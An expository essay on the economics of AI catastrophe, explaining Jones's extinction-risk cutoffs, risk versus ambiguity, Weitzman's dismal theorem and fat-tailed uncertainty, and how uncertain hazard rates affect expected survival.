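# Fat tails, ambiguity and robust decision rules in the economics of AI catastrophe

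## The choice between faster AI and the risk of catastrophe

The economics of AI catastrophe, a young branch of growth economics, studies how much danger a society should accept in return for the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence might bring. The United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. If machines learn to do research as well as other work, the number of human researchers will no longer limit the pace of invention, and growth could reach 10 percent or more. But many AI researchers warn that machines smarter than people, with goals that people did not intend, could cause human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

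Economists usually model this choice as one made by a planner, an imagined decision maker who sets AI policy for society as a whole. This lets them ask what policy would be best before asking whether firms and governments would adopt it. In most models the planner knows δ, the probability that going ahead with advanced AI ends in human extinction. Economists then calculate how high δ can be before AI stops being worth having.

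Nobody knows δ. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list estimates by well-known figures that range from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent. Over about a century, decision theorists have developed several rules for making choices when probabilities are unknown. Each is easiest to understand as a departure from the standard rule, expected utility.

### Expected utility and the ceiling on wealth

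Utility is the economist's measure of how good an outcome is. Expected utility is the rule that weights each outcome's utility by its probability and picks the option with the highest sum. With only two outcomes, extinction and survival, the sum for going ahead with AI is

δ × (utility of extinction) + (1 − δ) × (utility of survival with AI).

Jones sets the utility of extinction at zero. This zero point is arbitrary, but it means that life must have positive utility for anyone to prefer it to death.

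How much better is a rich future than a moderately comfortable one? The answer depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard "constant relative risk aversion" utility function, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. The function itself is

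u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ is exactly 1,

where c is consumption per person and ū is a constant that fixes how good it is to be alive at all.

If γ = 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to utility, the next doubling adds 0.25, and the one after that adds 0.125. Even infinitely many doublings would add only 1 in total, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Utility has a ceiling for every γ above 1, and economists call such a function bounded above. Log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling because every doubling adds the same amount.

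The gap between today's utility and the ceiling can be estimated, at least roughly, from data. Economists infer the value of a year of life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones uses about $250,000 for the United States, some six times yearly consumption per person. With γ = 2, that ratio puts today's utility at 6 and the ceiling at 7. A planner who risks extinction for infinite wealth therefore stands to lose 6 units of utility or gain 1, and breaks even when the probability of extinction is one in seven. Most of the rest of Jones's paper refines this calculation.

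### How much extinction risk growth can buy

Jones's paper is the benchmark for this literature, and later work cites its 2024 version. It has two models. In the simpler one, the planner decides how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a hazard rate of 1 percent, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1 percent chance of losing everything is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The AI adds 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

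Under log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that it takes 40 years to reach this point. By then consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent, a risk the planner considers worth taking. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and an accumulated risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with an accumulated risk of 2 percent.

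The second model replaces the running risk with a single throw of the dice. When society adopts the AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ; otherwise growth is faster from then on. The planner adopts if δ lies below a cutoff,

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI that goes well).

Jones computes this cutoff for AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent and for a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption immediately. He then repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

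| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the column for infinite consumption, the planner with γ = 2 rejects the gamble if the chance of extinction exceeds 7.1 percent, half the one in seven found above. The cutoff is lower because an economy without AI still grows at 2 percent a year and will get much of the way to the upper bound on utility, which leaves less for AI to add. At γ of 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so the planner accepts any gamble short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and cites it as a reason to prefer the bounded utility functions that most economists already use. Growiec and Prettner, whose model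 lets extinction arrive long after AI has taken over decisions, find the same dividing line, since only unbounded utility overturns their cautious result.

The main exception, shown in the two right-hand columns, is longer lives, which do not run into the ceiling. Doubling the years of life provides a benefit in the same units as the loss from extinction, so the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff for a singularity falls toward zero as the planner discounts the future less, but if AI also lowers mortality, the cutoff rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's examples.

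Jones does not offer these results as a policy. His models leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the danger has fallen. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's odds of dying are the same in both cases. Jones grants that many people would consider the first much worse.

A more basic weakness here is that the results depend on hazard rates Jones calls "completely made up". If the rate in the first model is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the risk from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, which exceeds the 10 percent gain. A planner with log utility would run the AI for forty years at the 1 percent rate, but would never switch it on at 2 percent. Jones remarks that our uncertainty surely covers both values.

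### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Discussions of probabilities that nobody can supply usually start with two books from 1921. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer who knows the fire records of ten thousand houses faces risk, while an entrepreneur with an untried product faces uncertainty. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), treated probability as a matter of logic, the degree to which an argument that falls short of proof supports its conclusion. He distinguished how high a probability is from the "weight" of the argument, meaning how much evidence stands behind that probability. A tested coin and an untested one may both get a probability of one half for heads, but the argument for the tested coin has much more weight.

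In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of postulates behaves as if maximising expected utility with some set of personal probabilities. Knight's entrepreneur may have no records to consult, but if his choices are consistent in this sense, he acts as if he had assigned probabilities, and an economist can infer them from his choices. On this view unmeasurable uncertainty is risk with personal probabilities, and for some decades economists seemed able to do without the distinction between the two.

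Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, answered with a thought experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and may bet $100 on red or on black. Many people choose red. But when the choice is between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

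No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red in the first pair implies that red is more likely than black, but preferring "black or yellow" in the second implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow counts equally on both sides. One of Savage's postulates also rules out the pattern. Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same on either bet, so changing that payoff should not change anyone's preference. People who choose this way favour the bets whose odds they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and held that a simple rule could describe it, though not one that maximises expected utility under any probabilities.

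Modern decision theory splits Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty in two, and the urn shows where the line runs.

*Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known. The bet on red is a case of risk.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of several probability distributions is correct. The urn may hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possible distributions. One of them is certainly correct, but the bettor has no grounds for choosing among them.

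*Misspecification* is the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. If someone has slipped a green ball into the urn, for example, the true distribution is not among the 61.

Economists often group ambiguity and misspecification as deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish them statistically. A decision maker has a family of models and weights over them. Ambiguity is doubt about the weights, and misspecification is doubt about the models themselves. Much of the older theory, following the statistician Abraham Wald, assumed that the family includes the correct model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider that assumption often questionable.

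The separation between ambiguity and misspecification can look artificial, as *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges. A decision maker worried about green balls could add the urns with green balls to her list and call the whole problem ambiguity. But a list long enough to contain every possible truth gives almost no guidance, because nearly any action turns out badly under some distribution. In practice, people reason with a short list that they don't fully trust. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) accordingly treats the difference as one of attitude, with the decision maker trusting her list under ambiguity but not under misspecification.

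AI risk involves both ambiguity and misspecification. The planner faces ambiguity when one researcher puts δ at 1 percent, another puts it at 30 percent, and nobody can show which is right. Misspecification occurs when the models behind all the estimates share a mistake. In Jones's model, for instance, extinction happens at the moment of adoption or not at all, while Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI with sound goals at the outset might drift, or cause slow damage that becomes fatal much later. If they are right, even a perfectly calibrated δ for the moment of adoption would omit the main danger. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, goes further and argues that nobody has yet conceived of some of the relevant events, so nobody can assign them a probability.

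None of this shows that expected utility is the wrong rule. In *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture the Australian Treasury published in 2026, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh grants that Knightian uncertainty makes the expected-value framework harder to apply, but warns that economists who abandoned cost–benefit analysis would lose their disciplined way of accounting for the size of the loss. A defender of Savage could add that the planner has to do something, and that any action will look from outside like a bet at some odds. Ellsberg would answer that a pattern of actions need not look like bets at any consistent odds, even if a single action does.

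### A decision problem with invented numbers

A small example lets us compare the rules. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The planner can proceed with advanced AI or stop. Human extinction has a utility of 0, a future without advanced AI has a utility of 1, and a successful transition to advanced AI has a utility of 1.25. These utilities already account for the falling value of extra consumption, so γ does not need to appear again. Stopping gives 1 for certain. Proceeding gives 0 with probability δ and 1.25 otherwise, so its expected utility is 1.25 × (1 − δ). Jones's cutoff formula gives the δ at which the two options are equal, which is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20 for these values. The planner proceeds if δ is below 0.20 and stops if it is above.

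A 25 percent gain is a fairly generous assumption about AI's benefits. With γ = 2, Jones's cutoffs correspond to a successful transition worth about 1.05 to 1.08 on this scale if AI only raises wealth, and a little over 1.4 if it also doubles life expectancy. The invented value of 1.25 lies between these, consistent with AI that brings great wealth and modestly longer lives.

The planner does not know δ and asks three experts, who answer 1 percent, 5 percent and 30 percent. The planner has no reason to trust one expert more than another, and so weights their answers equally.

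| Extinction probability | Utility of proceeding | Utility of stopping | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (first expert) | 1.2375 | 1 | Proceed |
| 5% (second expert) | 1.1875 | 1 | Proceed |
| 30% (third expert) | 0.875 | 1 | Stop |
| 12% (average) | 1.10 | 1 | Proceed |

The average is 12 percent, well below the cutoff. Proceeding is worth 1.10, which is 0.10 more than stopping. The decision to proceed is also not very sensitive to the weights. If the first two experts split the remaining weight equally, the third would need about 63 percent of the total before the planner stopped.

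The experts' disagreement does not affect this result. Expected utility is linear in probability, so averaging the three probabilities first and averaging the three expected utilities of proceeding both give 1.10. If all three experts had said 12 percent, based on excellent evidence, the figure and the choice would have been the same. The calculation ignores both what Keynes called the weight of evidence and the fact that, by the third expert's estimate, the planner is making a terrible mistake.

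The economist Danial Lashkari raised this issue in his slides on Jones's work on AI risk, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (dated 2023). He wrote the models as a single expected-utility problem, listed "Risk vs. Uncertainty" among the things to question, and sketched a version in which the planner has a set of extinction probabilities instead of one. The three experts' estimates form such a set. Is proceeding still the right choice if the planner does not trust the 12 percent and sees it only as the midpoint of a dispute that nobody can settle?

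## How the dismal theorem works

The planner in the last section lost nothing by averaging the experts' estimates, because with only two possible outcomes, expected utility depends only on the average probability. That changes when outcomes range from a slightly poorer world to a destitute one and the experts disagree about how wide the range is. Averaging a narrow distribution with a wide one gives a distribution with a narrow middle and long tails, and the tails can dominate the expected utility calculation. Doubt about probabilities can then matter a great deal, even to a planner who strictly follows expected utility.

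The dismal theorem, from Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows that under certain conditions the value of protecting future consumption has no upper limit, however much evidence society has gathered. Weitzman suggested that economists might therefore not need a separate theory of aversion to unknown odds, since expected utility theory would already account for it.

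### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a distribution covers its extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probability shrinks exponentially or faster, so each equal step outward cuts the remaining probability by at least a fixed proportion. In a fat tail, probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which doubling the size of a large event always divides its probability by roughly the same number.

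In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution of global warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. He chose both so that warming of 4.5°C or more by the end of the century has a probability of about 10 percent.

| Warming of at least | 3°C | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 22.3% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
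| Fat tail | 16.1% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The two curves are still close at 6°C but differ by a factor of nearly 400 at 20°C, and no record of past warming could show which is right.

Fat tails also make the worst event so far a poor guide to how bad the next record will be. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, illustrate this with hurricanes. Patricia, the most intense hurricane on record, beat the previous record for low central pressure by only about 1 percent in 2015, which suggests that intensity has a thin tail. Damage seems to have a fat one, since the costliest hurricane since 1980 did 10 percent more damage than the second costliest, which did 44 percent more than the third.

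### From an unknown spread to an infinite value

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. He works with the logarithm of C, Y = log C, which measures growth between the two periods. Y is 0 if consumption stays the same, and it goes to minus infinity as future consumption approaches zero.

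How much would the planner give up today to deliver one more unit of consumption in the future with certainty? The answer depends on marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Under constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility is C^(−γ). With γ = 2 it is 1 at today's consumption, 4 at half of it and 10,000 at a hundredth. Since C = e^Y, the planner's answer is

β × E[e^(−γY)],

where β discounts the future and E stands for the probability-weighted average. Statisticians call an average of this form a moment generating function, and they know a great deal about when it is finite.

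If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, it is always finite:

E[e^(−γY)] = e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

With μ = 0 and γ = 2, this is e^(2s²), which is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. A planner who knew s could put the right figure into the formula.

But suppose nobody knows s, and the planner has to estimate it from n past observations, which are loosely like n scientific studies. The planner starts with prior weights on the possible values of s. Weitzman assumes these weights shrink like s^(−m), a form that does not depend on the units used to measure growth. A larger m represents more prior knowledge. After the planner updates the weights on the observations using Bayes' rule, values of s far above the observed spread are very unlikely but not impossible, and for large s the weights shrink like s^(−(n+m)).

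To predict Y, the planner averages the normal curves for all values of s, using these weights. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has tails that shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.

This makes the moment generating function infinite. As s increases, the value of a sure future unit grows like e^(2s²), while the weight on s shrinks only as a power of s. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product rises without limit and the average over s is infinite. More observations raise the power, so the product starts its unlimited rise at a larger s, but no finite number of observations makes the average finite.

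The argument does not require a normal distribution. Weitzman allows almost any distribution with an unknown scale, including some that would rule out extreme outcomes if the scale were known. He also does not need γ to be constant, as long as relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

The amount of evidence still affects how far consumption must fall before marginal utility rises faster than probability falls. If past growth has varied little, this happens roughly where consumption is e^(−(n+m)/γ) of today's level. With γ = 2 and n + m = 6, that is about a twentieth, a terrible but imaginable world. With n + m = 100, it is about 2 × 10^(−22), too little for any human to survive on. This is why Weitzman worried less about asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions astronomers know fairly well, than about an unprecedented injection of greenhouse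 gases.

### The floor that closes the model

Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below some disastrously low level D, for "death", which made the price society should pay finite rather than infinite.

To choose D, Weitzman drew on the value of a statistical life. Jones used the equivalent value for a single year of life. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Weitzman needed a similar figure for civilisation, or for life on Earth, which he called λ and measured in multiples of consumption per person.

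When γ = 2 and the utility of death is set at zero, utility is 1/D − 1/C. At today's consumption (C = 1), utility is 1/D − 1 and marginal utility is 1, so a small probability q of death is equivalent to losing q × (1/D − 1) units of consumption. Therefore λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ). Estimates for individual lives suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought the value for civilisation must be much higher. At λ = 1,000, the floor is about 0.1 percent.

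The choice has large effects even without a fat tail. Suppose λ is 1,000 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 percent. Utility today is 1,000, and the risk lowers its expected value to 995. The planner would pay up to 83 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk, because any smaller payment leaves utility above 995.

The theorem says that, for any given amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ rises. If λ is fixed, enough data will bring expected marginal utility to its true value, but an economist advising on climate policy has limited data and no agreed λ.

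A simpler distribution makes it easier to see when the floor matters. Suppose the chance that future consumption falls below a share c of today's is c^k, so a higher k means a thinner tail. Let γ be 2, and move all the probability below the floor D onto the floor. With k = 1, outcomes above the floor contribute 1/D − 1 to expected marginal utility. The floor has probability D and marginal utility 1/D², so it adds 1/D, for a total of 2/D − 1. With k = 3, the total is 3 − 2D.

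| k | Chance of losing 99.9% or more | Expected marginal utility, floor at one thousandth | Expected marginal utility, floor at one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 15 | about 29 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 3 | about 3 |

Without a floor, expected marginal utility is finite only if k is greater than γ. The planner's choice of floor matters little when k is 3, but it determines the result when k is 1.

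The Student-t distribution has a fatter tail than the distribution in any row of this table. Squaring c, for example by lowering it from a thousandth to a millionth, also squares the probability c^k, which falls from one in a thousand to one in a million when k is 1. Far out in the Student-t tail, squaring c only divides the probability by a fixed number. The probability therefore falls more slowly than c^k for every positive k, so in Weitzman's model without a floor the answer is infinite for every positive γ.

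### Whether the tail is fat enough

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics but thought the theorem's conditions would seldom hold. Besides a fat tail, the theorem requires probability to shrink more slowly than marginal utility grows. Weitzman also assumes that the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail, which is much stronger than the assumption in the example above that consumption itself has one.

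Nordhaus also questioned the theorem's assumption that scientists learn how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide from repeated draws from an unknown distribution. Most of their knowledge comes from physics. Using Antarctic ice cores, he argued that a doubling of carbon dioxide is unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a limit of that kind removes the infinity from the theorem's result.

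Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He wrote that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm a very high temperature would do. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) applies the damage formula from DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, to warming of 10°C and gets a loss of 19 percent of output. Weitzman granted that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such high temperatures. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year for two centuries, this loss leaves people 44 times richer instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9 percent. With damage that mild, even a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures has little effect on policy.

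For direct evidence on collapses in consumption, Nordhaus examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. He then estimated how quickly such disasters become rarer as they get larger. His exponents, which correspond to k in the table above, range from about 2.3 to 4.5. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, and that economists rarely observe so much risk aversion.

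The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Nordhaus's threshold of 4 applies to exponents of the probability density, but he estimated his exponents from cumulative probabilities, for which the threshold is 3. At his lowest estimates, the answer is finite if γ = 2 but not if γ = 3. National slumps may also be a poor model for a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

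Nordhaus's objection shows that the theorem does not apply automatically. Anyone who invokes the theorem has to defend a particular tail, variable and value of γ. But the objection does not show that the tail is thin. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether estimated distributions of the climate's response decline exponentially or as a power law, and they found nothing in the empirical work that contradicted a fat tail.

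### How much the worst outcome matters

Constant relative risk aversion with γ above 1 can justify enormous spending to prevent an extremely unlikely catastrophe. Suppose that an asteroid might reduce everyone's consumption to zero and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Nordhaus points out that the planner would pay even if the probability of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Pindyck thinks the mistake is to let marginal utility become infinite as consumption approaches zero. He argues that it should become very large, perhaps some multiple of the value of a life, and then stop rising.

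His model shows how much difference this makes. He assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of it. Combining this with his two temperature distributions and γ = 2 gives the following values for expected marginal utility, which in his model measures how much limiting warming is worth.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
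|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 11% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | infinite |

With the limit at 8°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for action. It puts more probability on warming of 2 to 4°C, and those outcomes carry more weight once extreme ones count for less. Pindyck is therefore right that the case for a strong climate policy does not require a fat tail, and that a fat tail does not always strengthen it.

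But the right-hand column keeps growing as the limit moves outward. Warming of 100°C is physically absurd, but in this model it corresponds to consumption at 1 percent of today's level, the floor that Weitzman derived from the ordinary value of a statistical life. In 2011 Weitzman called infinity a "side show" that had distracted people from the real problem, which is that reasonable choices of limit produce very different answers. By his own rough calculation, if a life is worth 200 years of income and greenhouse gases reach a level that gives a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction, each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid that risk. The figure would be lower because the event is far off and higher because all future people would be lost, but nobody can determine either adjustment precisely.

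Another way to keep utility finite is to change the utility function. Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, replaced constant relative risk aversion with a more flexible form, which in effect adds a constant to consumption before calculating utility. If that constant is a tenth of today's consumption and γ is 2, marginal utility at zero consumption is 100 instead of infinite. Conte and Kelly report that Millner's results barely depend on his parameter once it exceeds 1. Some empirical estimates are far above 1, but others are negative, and a negative value does not keep utility finite. Millner shows that a sensible utility function can remove both the infinity and the sensitivity, but he cannot yet show that people's preferences have that form.

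Conte and Kelly also collect calculations of what society would pay to eliminate warming. In one by Newbold and Daigneault, the answer is about 10 percent of consumption every year if consumption cannot fall below 0.5 percent of its current level, and 99 percent if the floor is one ten-millionth. In one by Costello and colleagues, the answer stays between 3 and 5 percent for any temperature limit from 20 to 50°C, provided that 11°C of warming costs only a fifth of output. In DICE, an economy without carbon emissions costs about 7.4 percent of world output. Once society is willing to pay more than that, the practical advice is to stop emitting, just as it would be if the answer were infinite.

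### What an infinite marginal value implies for policy

The theorem gives the value of the first unit of consumption that the planner transfers to the future with certainty. An infinite value for that unit does not imply that the planner should transfer everything.

Suppose the planner can transfer consumption to the future one for one. Sending a tenth of today's consumption guarantees future people at least that much, so with γ = 2 their marginal utility can be no higher than 100. Sending half guarantees them at least as much as people today have left, so there is no reason to send more. Larry Karp made this argument in 2009, as Conte and Kelly recount. The transfer creates a floor under future consumption, which the model lacked, and the transfer's total value is finite although its first unit has infinite value.

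In 2014, John Horowitz and Andreas Lange examined the case where the transfer may fail. According to Conte and Kelly, they found that a planner with a sufficiently reliable way of helping people in the worst states will spend only part of today's consumption on it. As it becomes less likely to work in those states, the planner spends more, and eventually everything. This happens because unreliable protection never guarantees a minimum level of consumption. For instance, a measure that adds 10 percent to consumption in every possible future adds almost nothing to a future in which people have almost nothing. However much the planner has already spent, the worst outcomes remain almost as bad, so the next unit of spending is still worth an infinite amount.

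Nordhaus made the related complaint that the theorem contains no policies. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes affect every option equally and drop out of the comparison. Millner showed that when a measure works, the planner needs at least enough of it to thin the tail until total willingness to pay is finite. This minimum may be very small if the measure is effective.

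This objection is the most damaging to the theorem as a guide to spending. It shows that an infinite marginal value need not imply an infinite sacrifice, without assuming that tails are thin or that catastrophe is tolerable. It gives no general reassurance, because whether the sacrifice is finite depends on what the protection does in the worst states. Conte and Kelly say that economists do not yet know whether real methods of cutting emissions meet the conditions for a finite answer.

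In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) conceded much of what critics had disputed. He derived an infinite price for carbon in a simplified model where cutting emissions raises future consumption by a percentage, and called it "an absurd result!" He listed several ways the model could be wrong, including the shape of the tail and the utility function, and described Millner's overall assessment of the criticisms as fair. He now presented the theorem as a warning that economists should examine extreme outcomes before leaving them out.

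Weitzman never gave up the view that fat tails favour caution. In 2011 he argued that if a policymaker thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right, policy should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly ignoring the other. This argument assumes that the precautions carry no comparable danger, but he noted that some remedies for climate change might, since buried carbon dioxide could escape. His list of other possible catastrophes that might each need their own tail estimate included "runaway rogue computers".

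## What fat tails mean when the catastrophe is extinction by AI

Weitzman's theorem concerns people whose consumption might fall toward zero. Its infinite result depends on utility falling without limit as that happens. In growth models of AI, the catastrophe usually kills everybody, and utility is zero from then on. Utility in such a model never falls below zero, so it cannot produce an infinite result in the same way.

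### A loss with a limit

If extinction is the worst outcome, the planner can lose at most the whole value of the future. That value is finite if the planner discounts later years enough. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a planner would accept in two situations. In one, AI either kills everyone immediately or brings rapid growth forever. In the other, AI brings the same growth but then kills everyone on a known date. The figures below assume 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

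| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 (log) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The planner with γ = 1.5 accepts certain extinction after 196 years because utility that far ahead counts less than 0.3 percent as much as utility today. A planner facing an infinite loss could never accept certain extinction, however distant.

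The bottom rows allow far less risk than Jones's results, which allowed about 5 percent at γ = 2. Much of the gap comes from the choice of zero point. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ = 2, this puts today's utility at 99.998 percent of the ceiling, which leaves AI almost nothing to add. Jones's value of life puts today's utility at 86 percent of the ceiling. No one could live on a 47,000th of today's consumption. If subsistence were a hundredth of it, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 0.5 percent instead of 0.001 percent. The loss from extinction is finite in every version, but its size relative to the possible gain depends heavily on the consumption level at which economists choose to set utility to zero.

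Extinction also changes what protection is worth. In Weitzman's model, a sure unit of future consumption is enormously valuable because the people who receive it might have almost nothing. If nobody is alive, the unit is worth nothing, so a higher risk of extinction makes saving for the future less attractive. The planner gains by lowering δ instead. In the invented problem, where success is worth 1.25, lowering δ by one percentage point is worth 0.0125, whether δ starts at 30 percent or 1 percent.

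Each percentage point of extinction risk lowers the value of proceeding by the same amount, so only the mean of beliefs about δ matters in a one-off choice, however widely they are spread. Proceeding is still worth 1.10, as it was under the three experts' estimates, at the widest spread, which is an 88 percent chance that AI is harmless and a 12 percent chance that it is sure to kill everyone. The unknown spread in Weitzman's model had no upper limit, but an extinction probability cannot exceed 1.

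The loss from extinction can still be infinite if the planner does not discount the future at all. Growiec and Prettner note that a future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value, while any future that ends has finite value. But if utility has a ceiling, even a small constant risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids, makes the expected loss finite. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity would survive for 1,000 years on average without AI, so AI can destroy at most 1,000 years on average.

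### Uncertain hazard rates and survival

The spread of beliefs starts to matter when the danger lasts for many years. Suppose the yearly hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. The chance of surviving T years at a constant hazard h is e^(−hT). Over 100 years, that is 90 percent at the low rate and 14 percent at the high one, for an average of 52 percent. A planner who averaged the hazards first would get 1.05 percent a year and a survival chance of only 35 percent.

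The extra 17 percentage points arise because each year of survival is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose there are 200 inhabited planets, half with each hazard. Extinction tends to come sooner on the dangerous planets, so safe ones make up a growing share of those still inhabited. After 50 years, about 95 safe planets and 37 dangerous ones remain, and their average hazard has fallen from 1.05 to 0.63 percent, although the hazard on each planet has not changed. After a century the average is 0.35 percent. A planner who does not know the hazard on their own planet should lower their estimate in the same way as the years pass. The calculation with a constant 1.05 percent leaves out this learning.

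The chance of survival is a convex function of the hazard, so it falls more slowly as the hazard rises. Raising the annual hazard from 0.1 to 1.05 percent lowers the chance of surviving a century by 55 percentage points, but raising it from 1.05 to 2 percent lowers that chance by only another 21. Spreading beliefs about the hazard around the same average therefore raises the expected chance of survival, because the gain at the low end exceeds the loss at the high end.

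The effect grows with time. It is less than half a percentage point after ten years, but over very long periods it can also produce a fat tail in how long humanity lasts. Suppose the planner's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with the same average of 1.05 percent. The chance of surviving T years is then 1/(1 + 0.0105T), a power law. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 9 percent, compared with 0.003 percent if the hazard were exactly 1.05 percent. Extinction is eventually certain, but humanity's expected lifespan is infinite, as Growiec and Prettner also point out in a footnote.

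How much uncertainty about the hazard affects the choice about AI depends on the discount rate. If the annual hazard is again equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent, a stream of one unit of utility a year that ends with extinction is worth 26.1 units at a discount rate of 3 percent. It would be worth 24.7 if the hazard were known to be the average of the two. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the corresponding values are 189 and 80.

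Uncertainty about the hazard can still be bad news, because it often raises the average hazard, which the comparison holds fixed. A planner who was sure the hazard was 0.1 percent a year, and then learned that it might equally well be 2 percent, would see the chance of surviving the century fall from 90 to 52 percent. If experts instead estimate the chance of extinction over the whole century, the planner can average their estimates directly, without any correction.

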